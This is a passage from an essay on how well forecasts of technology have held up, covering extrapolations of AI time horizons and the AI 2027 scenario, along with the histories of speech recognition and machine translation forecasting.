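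Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice when she made the January 2026 forecast that soon looked too conservative. The best 50% horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR then estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the five-hour model. She had come third in the AI Digest survey, so this was not a careless forecast. If the work week reported in November is a 50% horizon, it is at about her 80th percentile.

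Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar correction, reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Both had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and several new models continued the faster trend, Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one.

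Forecasts that expect a break from the trend can also fail. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that companies' much larger investment in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could produce a jump in 2025. Such a jump might have taken the 50% horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the long-run rate, without any very large jump, so extending the recent trend would have given a better forecast than relying on those arguments.

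### The pace of *AI 2027*

Errors about a single trend become harder to judge when a forecast combines many of them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, used trend extrapolation alongside war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The simplest way to compute the pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo used to grade it is:

Pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

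OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI's valuation reached that level by October, after about six months, so on this calculation it grew at about one third of the scenario's pace.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested progress was at about 75% of the scenario's overall pace, up from their first figure of 65%. The scenario has AI taking over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months (21/0.65), until late 2027. At 75% it would take 28 months, so the small revision brings the date forward by four months.

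The estimate of the overall pace depends on how one combines the predictions. Grouping them into categories first gave 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure. Todd, using their August update, puts the pace at 70% to 90%. A pace below 100% is also less of a failure than it sounds, because the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year but gave later median dates.

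The grade for the time horizon depends heavily on what counts as the original forecast. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace expected on a central path from the model behind the scenario. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published, because the graph contained an error. A reader who replied to tdo in August 2025 noted that the graph showed a horizon of four hours by the end of that year. Eight months later, the best published figure was still 1.5 hours. Readers who took the graph as the forecast could fairly call it much too fast.

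Grades can also change when scorers revise their estimates of the past. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo said that AI was speeding up AI research less than in the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's new estimate for Anthropic to put this speedup five months ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall rate of progress was about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. The five-month lead is therefore very uncertain, and it covers only one company.

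### Extending an input instead of the ability

Moravec's forecast failed because he extrapolated the growth in computer speed and assumed that humanlike intelligence would follow. An AI system's ability also depends on its algorithms, its training data and how people use it. Kurzweil's chess forecast avoided this problem because he extrapolated ratings, which measure how well a program plays and so reflect everything that affects its play.

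AI capabilities can also improve faster than an input grows. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure, since companies keep such figures secret. If they were right, a forecaster who looked only at the size of the largest training run would have expected little progress in a year when benchmark scores rose sharply.

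One answer is to forecast "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland do this in their model. But forecasters must still estimate how much effective compute a given ability requires, which is the step Moravec got wrong.

### Straight lines on the wrong scale

The standard remedy for Todd's mistake of reading benchmark gains in percentage points is to extrapolate the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the score p. Doubling the odds almost doubles a very low score, from 2% to about 4%, but raises a score of 50% to only 67% and a score of 90% to only about 95%. Multiplying the odds by the same factor at regular intervals produces an S-shaped curve, and the score never exceeds 100%.

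A forecaster who extrapolates on the right scale still has to choose the right rate, and rates differ between benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, the odds of success rose about eightfold on both Cybench and OSWorld, but only 2.2-fold on FrontierMath and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, measured from the scores after o3. The difference is partly because the starting scores for Cybench and OSWorld did not include o3. But a forecaster who applied the Cybench rate to SWE-bench Verified would have predicted about 96%, a much larger error than the median respondent's.

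METR's series also has a scale problem, although it already uses multiples of time. The usual method assumes that each tenfold increase in task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian relaxed that assumption, using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises roughly as METR assumes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

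This is a possible reason for caution about the 2024 speed-up, since models may have passed quickly through a range of tasks that differed little in difficulty. But it can't explain the growth since then in the same way, because the 50% horizon rose from about two hours in August 2025 to about twelve in February 2026, both well above the flat part of Fithian's curve.

### Ceilings and tests that run out

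Even a trend on the right scale may slow down, and the early data seldom show when. Many technologies follow a logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₀)))

Here s is the date, L is the ceiling, s₀ is the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and k is the growth rate. Long before s₀, the formula is almost the same as L × e^(k(s − s₀)), an ordinary exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the halfway date later by (ln 2)/k leaves the early part of the curve nearly unchanged. Forecasters can therefore estimate k from early data, but they can't tell a low ceiling that will be approached soon from a high one that will be approached much later.

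METR did not fit a logistic curve because tiny changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. It found that an exponential fits the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. That supports extending the exponential for a few more doublings, but it does little to rule out growth stopping, as it did for iPod storage in Brooks's example.

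A benchmark limits how high scores can go, because it has a finite number of problems and some turn out to be faulty. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have errors, and only 87% were solved by any of the many models it has tested. A score that stops rising near that level may not mean that AI has stopped improving. Benchmarks can also change over time. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so scores from different months don't measure quite the same thing.

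The time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can measure it only with tasks that are long enough. In a new version of its test, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. One measurement this uncertain can hardly show whether the trend has changed.

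Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated growth rate of time horizons less than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that stretches all the task lengths equally leaves the growth rate unchanged. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would shift a forecast of when AI will handle a real eight-hour task by about five months at the faster doubling rate and eight at the slower one. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

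### Tests that measure too little

The tasks behind these trends are tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who lacks background knowledge of the project. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends outside software, including in self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons, so an eight-hour figure for software can't be applied to other work.

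Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the difference is now enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimated that the best models in September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 and 177 times the horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes that he derived from data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he compared estimates for the same models.

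Naam's exact ratios deserve less trust than his general point. He inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores, not from a METR measurement, so it is itself an extrapolation. The 80% level also makes his result very sensitive to requests that nobody could complete as stated, which METR removes from its test but which remain in office work. If a tenth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible, a model has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80%. If more than a fifth are impossible, even a perfect worker can't reach 80%.

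A smaller test supports the same conclusion without relying on that calculation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capability index. The benchmark trend may therefore be accurate and still lead to a poor forecast of when AI can do such jobs.

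### Judgement inside an extrapolation

Forecasters who use a trend to predict when an event will happen must judge what point on the trend the event corresponds to. Kokotajlo and Lifland are trying to predict when there will be an Automated Coder, which they define as an AI system that a company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to dismiss all its human software engineers. For some time, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that this would require an 80% time horizon of three years of human work. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he cut that to one year.

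At a steady doubling every four months, the difference between one year and three shifts the forecast date by more than six months. He made the change because the model impressed him, not because of a measurement, so his forecast rested partly on a measured trend and partly on the kind of overall impression that trend extrapolation is supposed to replace. The change may have been a good decision, but the graph can't show that.

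*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this a huge weakness and says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the forecast a great deal. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to track how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They measure the gain over unaided speed, so engineers working at 1.5 times that speed have a gain of 0.5, and they extrapolate the rate at which the gain doubles. This series is closer to the event they want to forecast, but they still have to judge how large a gain an Automated Coder would bring.

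## Speech recognition and what missed dates show

Forecasters of speech recognition had decades of measured error rates to extrapolate and experienced researchers to ask, yet some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Bill Gates of Microsoft and others predicted dates that proved too early. By 2010, critics took the missed dates and a levelling-off in accuracy as signs that the goal was out of reach, but error rates began to fall quickly about a year later. Marcus treats a missed date as a reason to doubt the same person's next one. The history of speech recognition can test the stronger claim that a long run of missed dates shows a capability is far off.

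### Pierce's letter of 1969

In 1952 Bell Labs had a machine that recognised single spoken digits with 97% accuracy, provided one particular person was speaking. According to the lecture slides *Speech Recognition*, such a machine gets a seven-digit phone number right only about 80% of the time, since 0.97^7 is about 0.81. Errors compound in the same way over a sentence, and ordinary speech uses tens of thousands of words instead of ten. In 1965 Nilo Lindgren wrote in *Machine recognition of human language* that machines able to recognise natural speech seemed "still far away".

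John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had questioned Minsky in 1961, used nearly the same words in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Three years before the letter, he had chaired the committee that wrote a critical report on machine translation. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's argument that people hear much less of what others say than they think, and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need about as much intelligence and knowledge of English as a native speaker. He also called the research a deception and a waste of money. Bell Labs stopped its own work on speech recognition and resumed it several years later.

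"Far away" has no date, so nobody can score it, but general speech recognition did take more than forty years. Pierce's reason for expecting this has held up less well. Later recognisers also guessed what they had not clearly heard, but they did it with statistics. They looked for the words e that gave the largest value of

p(e) × p(f | e)

where f is the recorded sound, p(e) is how likely those words are in English, and p(f | e) is how likely they are to produce that sound. A program can estimate p(e) by counting how often each word follows the two before it. It then prefers "serve as the inspiration" to the similar-sounding "serve as the installation" without understanding either. Pierce was right that recognition depends on expectations about language, but he had no way of knowing how far crude expectations would go.

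In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency began a $15 million speech-understanding programme with modest targets. A system had to understand 90% of sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, spoken by cooperative people in a quiet room, and could take a few times as long as the speech itself. By 1976 four systems understood between 24% and 95% of sentences. The best, Harpy, took 80 times as long as the speech, although the target had assumed a computer that was very fast for the period. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Roger Moore's timeline of the field, quotes the speech scientist Dennis Klatt's complaint that five years of funding had produced nothing better than "a one-man-year Ph.D. thesis".

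### Bill Gates's dates

Gates was forecasting speech recognition long before he became known for getting it wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates* reports that in January 1987 he expected highly advanced voice recognition software by 2007. Schreiber's *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* reports that on 1 October 1997 he said that within ten years, so again by 2007, "we will have perfected speech recognition and speech output well enough" for them to become a standard part of the interface.

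He had some reason for confidence in 1997. Moore (2005) recalls in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* that the company Dragon had surprised the field that April with the first commercial program for dictating at a natural pace, and that IBM followed in June.

Gates's later dates varied a lot. Tilkov (2005), in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*, passes on Matthew Thomas's list of Gates's claims since 1997 about when speech recognition would become mainstream. The list has 17 dates, ranging from 2001 to 2015, plus "Windows XP". Gates was more careful in an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*. He said error rates had come "down, down, down, down", but it was hard to pick a date when speech would be better than the keyboard.

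Error rates had come down, but mostly on one test at a time. Moore compares machines with people by how much noise it takes to make a human listener err as often as the machine. By this measure, he estimates that machines improve by 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but only 0.2 overall. Anyone who assumed that speech recognition in general was improving as fast as results on the latest test would have overestimated the rate of progress more than threefold.

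Some of Gates's forecasts were about how widely speech recognition would be used. In March 2004 he said that speech would be "in every device" within ten years, which was close to true of new smartphones by 2014. In February 2008 he said that Microsoft expected people to make more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years, according to the Associated Press's *Bill Gates says Microsoft is pushing touchscreen and speech technology* (2008). That did not happen, even though recognition improved enormously soon afterwards. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) defended him by saying that things might just be moving more slowly than expected. This is a fair defence of his forecast about perfected recognition, but not of the one about searches, because people may go on typing however well machines recognise speech.

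### An obituary in 2010

In *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) declared speech recognition dead. He wrote that accuracy in unrestricted conversation had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, while people reached up to 98%. Until then, accuracy had risen with faster computers and larger collections of text, but neither helped after 2001, and a new check at Carnegie Mellon University in 2006 gave the same result. The collections had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion in 2006. The Pentagon's research agency had moved its funding elsewhere, and Fortner concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end".

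Fortner based his plateau on few measurements. By his own account, the US standards institute last tested conversational speech recognition in 2002, so his claim about most of the decade depended on the 2006 check. That check did support a narrower claim, that feeding more text to the same kind of recogniser would not bring it to human level. But Fortner went further, arguing that machines would need artificial intelligence before they could recognise speech, which is close to Pierce's view, and that the flattening of accuracy had also ended the story that AI was about to arrive.

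### Neural networks and human parity

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the machine gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number actually spoken. In August 2011, little more than a year after Fortner's essay, Microsoft reported an error rate of 18.5% on Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded phone calls. Moore's timeline lists this as a 33% improvement on traditional methods, which implies that their error rate was about 28%.

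Traditional recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds. The recognisers searched for the most probable chain. Microsoft's researchers used a neural network with many layers to estimate which speech sound each short slice of audio belonged to, but kept much of the rest of the system. Later designs replaced more of it, until a network could turn audio directly into letters.

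People still underestimated how much speech recognition would improve. In March 2014 Google's Larry Page said that it was "not very good". In July 2015 Li Deng, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the new methods, said that "all the low-hanging fruit" in deep learning had gone. His colleague Xuedong Huang was more accurate. In January 2016 he predicted parity with humans within three years, but called understanding "a different story". In August 2017 he announced that Microsoft had reached parity.

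Whether a speech recognition system has reached human parity depends on which people it is compared with and which recordings are used. Toth (2017), in *Comparison ASH/HSR; ChiME*, complained that conference papers claiming near-human recognition all relied on the same old study for their human comparison. Microsoft did measure human transcribers for its first parity claim, in October 2016. On Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic, professionals got 5.9% of the words wrong and the system did about as well. In March 2017 IBM reported that transcribers could get this down to 5.1%, a figure that Microsoft's system matched that August. The 2016 system had therefore reached parity by Microsoft's human figure but not by IBM's. On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's transcribers got 6.8% of the words wrong and its system got 10.3% wrong.

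Speech with street noise or a regional accent is harder to recognize than either set of calls. In 2012, Birmingham City Council's £11 million phone system could not recognize the local accent. In a test of 1,600 searches that year, Apple's Siri correctly resolved 68% in a quieter setting and 62% on a loud street. Four years after Microsoft's second parity claim, voice assistants still failed to respond to many requests from people with Caribbean or Cockney accents, according to a 2021 report quoted in the lecture slides on speech recognition.

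### The same questions for 24 years

Moore's surveys of speech researchers provide the best evidence on how specialists saw this history as it happened. In 1997 he gave people at a workshop on speech recognition twelve statements and asked them to write down the year in which each would become true, or an X for "never". He repeated the twelve statements in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, adding others along the way. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the results of all five rounds. The table shows median dates, with the share who answered "never" in brackets:

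| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 (0%) | 2010 (15%) | 2015 (6%) | 2016 (3%) | 2020 (0%) |
| Booking flights by voice over the phone is the norm | 2007 (5%) | 2010 (14%) | 2022 (37%) | 2032 (41%) | 2030 (5%) |
| A caller can chat to a machine for over ten minutes without noticing | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
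| Accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
| All twelve original statements | 2010 (17%) | 2020 (22%) | 2028 (28%) | 2025 (17%) | 2030 (2%) |

Between 1997 and 2009, the overall median forecast date moved 18 years later, although only 12 years passed. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future seemed "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". The forecast date for matching a human transcriber moved 15 years later between 1997 and 2009, then moved five years earlier, to 2030, and stayed there.

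The rounds are not perfectly comparable because different people answered each time. The number of respondents also fell from 127 in 2009 to 21 in 2021, so a 5% share for "never" in 2021 was one person. Fewer than half of the attendees at the first two workshops replied. Medians are the safest summary because they are little affected by extreme answers, such as one respondent's prediction in 2003 that the need for speech research would end in the year 10000.

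The predicted dates moved later for different reasons. Moore and Marxer's 2016 paper of the same title reports that respondents doubted voice booking because websites had become an easier way to buy a ticket, which even a perfect speech recogniser would not have changed. In 1997 the specialists predicted that voice booking would become routine 43 years before a machine could pass for human on the phone, but by 2021 they gave both the same date.

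Read literally, the statement about dictation probably came true within a year or so of January 2007, when Windows Vista was released with speech recognition, since most new PCs ran Windows. That makes the 1997 date about seven years too early and the 2003 date a few years too late. Yet the median answer in 2009 was 2015, presumably because respondents were thinking of dictation that people would want to use. At a demonstration in 2006, Vista had turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all".

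The respondents' median dates imply that two of the twelve statements had come true by 2021. These were dictation on most new PCs (2020) and phone menus that accept more than spoken digits (2021). Moore and Marxer also count voice recognition at home as having come true, although its median was 2022. Many of the statements are loosely worded. For example, "Accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber" doesn't specify whose speech or in what conditions, so Huang could announce parity in 2017 while specialists surveyed in 2021 could still expect it to take another nine years.

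The specialists did much better than Kurzweil, who had predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking. In 2003, 47% of the specialists said this would never happen, and the median date was 2100. But in 2009 Moore found no correlation between respondents' optimism and how long they had worked on speech.

The specialists at the 1997 workshop also agreed not to publish their answers, which were surprisingly negative, in case they put off funders. The public heard Gates's forecast that year but did not see the specialists' until 2005. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", explaining that this had been valid for 25 years and would stay valid for another 25. The overall median forecast was indeed ten years away in 2015 and nine in 2021.

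### What ordinary people expected

Moore, Li and Liao also surveyed the public after Siri had made speech recognition familiar, using a modified version of the specialists' questions. They reported in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016) that ordinary people were more optimistic than the experts. A second survey asked people what they used. Most still preferred typing to talking, and they cited accuracy, privacy and the need to be online as the main obstacles.

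Their habits were therefore a better guide to the next few years than their expectations. Two other findings in Moore's timeline, both from the summer of 2016, fit this. A Stanford study found that speech recognition had overtaken typing, but another study found that only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public. The specialists seem to have understood this problem better than Gates. In 2015, seven years after his forecast about searches, 44% of them said that speech would never replace text-based web search, and the median date was 2061.

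### How much a missed date should count

The number of missed dates is a poor guide to how far off a capability is, because it depends on how often people make predictions. Speech recognition would have been just as hard whether Gates had named one date or a hundred. The years that pass without success do provide evidence, but it is weaker than it seems.

Suppose a forecaster in 1997 thinks there is an even chance that existing methods will be enough. If they are, she gives success a 10% chance each year. If the field needs a new idea, she gives it 2%. The chance of twelve years passing without success is 0.9^12, or 28%, if existing methods are enough, and 0.98^12, or 78%, if they aren't. After twelve such years, she should be about 74% sure that the field needs a new idea. But her estimate of the chance of success within the next ten years falls only from 42% to 31%. The numbers are invented,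 and a forecaster who started out more confident in existing methods would have to change her mind more, but twelve years without success still fall far short of showing that success is remote.

Extrapolating from the shifts in predicted dates would have given a worse forecast. In the surveys, the average predicted wait grew from 13 years in 1997 to 19 in 2009. Had that trend continued, the predicted date would never have arrived, but by 2015 the wait had fallen to ten years.

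The receding dates did show that the specialists did not understand well what was limiting accuracy. In 2003, 41% of them said that most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models. That share fell to 29% in 2009 and to zero by 2021. Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's work on statistical recognition, had compared these models to the wheel, and Klatt had said privately in 1987 that neural networks would not lead to anything. If the standard method was the main obstacle, people who expected to keep using it could hardly predict when that obstacle would be removed.

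Church (2003), in *Speech and language processing*, left more room for surprise. He described steady progress over decades, but also "major dislocations" that overturn basic assumptions, and asked what would happen once enormous amounts of storage became cheap. This gave him a reason not to assume that the next decade would look like the last, but it did not give him a date for better recognition.

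Gates and Fortner both wrongly assumed that the trend they saw would continue. Gates expected error rates to keep falling until recognition was perfect, while Fortner expected accuracy to stay level. Neither separated the limits of the current method from the difficulty of the problem, although Fortner had the evidence to do so. If ten times more data no longer helps a recogniser, that is a reason to expect little from more data, but it is much weaker evidence about a recogniser that learns in a different way.

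Nobody in 2010 could have dated the change with much confidence, but it was easier to forecast once it had begun. Error rates on conversational speech fell from 18.5% in August 2011 to the 8% that Google and IBM reported in May 2015, halving about every three years. At that pace, they would have reached 5.9%, Microsoft's figure for professional transcribers, in the autumn of 2016, which is when Microsoft first claimed parity. This calculation uses hindsight, since in 2015 people usually put human error at about 4%, but even that target gives a date in 2018. The specialists' median forecast in 2015 was 2030. They may have been thinking of noisy rooms and strong accents, but they had also seen their predicted dates move later over the previous eighteen years.

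## Machine translation and claims that machines cannot do it

Pierce doubted machine translation before he doubted speech recognition. Some people promised results within five years, others said that machines would never do the job, and a few made the narrower claim that machines would need a new method. Translation is a good test of all three claims because the first famous forecast dates from 1954 and researchers now compare machines with human translators every year.

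### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian fed in more than 60 sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had only six rules and 250 dictionary entries for word stems and endings. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents. The rules used code numbers on neighbouring entries to choose between them or change the word order. For example, the Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of". The entry for *nauka* ("science") carried a code that selected the second meaning, so the machine printed "science of".

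Leon Dostert, who ran the project at Georgetown, and the linguist Paul Garvin chose the sentences themselves. They included no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and they kept nearly all the verbs in the third person. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences that followed the same few patterns. The sentences on general subjects depended on codes that worked only for those particular words. Hutchins found one elaborate series of steps that served only to produce "site" instead of "place".

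Dostert warned that nobody could yet feed a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he also said that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had one rule for about every 42 entries, so he expected each rule to cover roughly five times as many entries in a much larger system.

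Dostert's forecast is hard to score because "important functional areas" is so vague. In 1964 the US Air Force began translating about 100,000 Russian words a day by machine, with people correcting the output, which could generously be counted as almost fulfilling the forecast. But Dostert thought the experiment had given no sign that human editing was necessary, and by that standard his forecast was decades too early. The demonstration brought Georgetown about $400,000 from the CIA over three years and nearly $1.5 million later, though its researchers dropped the 1954 coding scheme after a few months.

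### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, became the first person with a research post in machine translation when MIT hired him in 1951. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote in *Machine Translation* that fully automatic, high-accuracy translation seemed out of the question in the near future. He said it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that became much more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two.

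By 1960 he had gone much further. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, said he could almost prove that a machine would never match an experienced human translator without human help, "not only in the near future but altogether". The argument itself is in an appendix, Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The argument then goes as follows:

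1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English sees at once that John's box was in the enclosure, and a translator must know this to choose the right word in another language.
2. The surrounding words do not settle the matter for a machine. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that enough words on either side would fix the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for an intelligent reader.
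3. Such a reader also knows that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
4. To supply a machine with all knowledge of this kind, people would have to give it a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical".
5. An encyclopedia would still not be enough, because people work out facts that they have never stored. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.
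6. Sentences like this may be rare, but as long as they sometimes occur, a person has to check the machine's work.

Macklovitch (1995) notes that the example itself needs the kind of reasoning in the fifth step. To understand it, a reader must know the sizes of boxes and pens and also work out that a box won't fit inside something smaller.

Bar-Hillel also warned that early progress could mislead. If a program finds the right English word for sixteen of the twenty words in a Russian sentence and leaves three options for each of the other four, it has cut the possible translations from tens of thousands to 81 and seems to have done most of the work. But he expected the remaining choices to take many times the effort already spent, and thought that a few per cent would always be out of reach.

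However, the same 1960 survey contains a weaker claim, that machines would never consistently produce high-quality translations unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". This leaves open what a learning machine might do, whereas the appendix rules out any "existing or imaginable program". Two years later, Bar-Hillel mostly dropped the exception for learning machines. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he called speculation about them premature at best and said that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

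### What ALPAC found

*Language and Machines* (1966) is the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which Pierce chaired. The US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, and three of its agencies wanted advice on whether to continue. Unlike Bar-Hillel, the committee argued mainly from costs and tests.

At the Air Force's translation centre, machine translation with human editing cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. The centre paid its own translators $40 and contractors $33. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its translations better than the Air Force's edited machine output. The government also had no shortage of translators, since the cheaper service had about 4,000 under contract and used only about 300 in an average month.

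The committee also cited a test of how well people could read the results. The table shows how much worse readers did than with a human translation of the same Russian documents:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
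| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are smaller than one might expect from samples of machine output, such as one program's rendering of guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". ALPAC noted that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration read better than the output of four systems ten years later, because Dostert and Garvin had chosen simple sentences and the later systems had to translate a real article on space biology.

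The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it did not say that machine translation was impossible. It thought sudden success very unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out, and it quoted the MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would "some day" be feasible and economical. It also wanted some research to continue. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and the committee's list of work worth supporting included experiments in translation.

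Few people remembered these qualifications. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and left the public with the message that machine translation was hopeless. The committee's forecast may therefore have held up partly because of the report itself, since a field without money seldom makes fast progress. But more money could not have bought the computers and huge collections of electronic text that later systems relied on.

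### Translation from examples

Those collections became available in the 1990s. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, credits them with changing the field, after early attempts to add knowledge of grammar and meaning had improved translation less than researchers expected. Statistical systems learned from texts that people had already translated, such as the English and French versions of Canadian parliamentary debates. The method came from the same IBM group as statistical speech recognition. Both used the same formula to find the most probable English words, but the translation system started from a foreign sentence instead of recorded sound.

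Bar-Hillel had advised against almost exactly this statistical approach. He thought researchers overrated statistics and that machines should never choose a word only because it was the most frequent. His reason was that readers can miss the mistakes in a smooth translation and act on them. That danger is real, but the statistical approach still worked much better than hand-written rules.

Machine translation also became useful long before it was as good as a person's. In 1962 Bar-Hillel used a rough calculation to argue that poor translations waste more time than they save. He assumed that a translator needs two hours for a page, which a scientist can then read in six minutes, while a machine needs only a minute but its output takes twelve minutes to read. With 100 readers, the machine's version adds ten hours of reading. But by the same figures, machine translation saves time overall when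 a page has fewer than 20 readers. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page is usually the translation's only reader, and millions of people used free translation services this way while the quality was still well below a professional's.

In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural network. Such a network represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the other words in the sentence, so "pen" gets different numbers beside "ink" than beside "toy box". The network learns this difference from examples, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

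### How good the translations are

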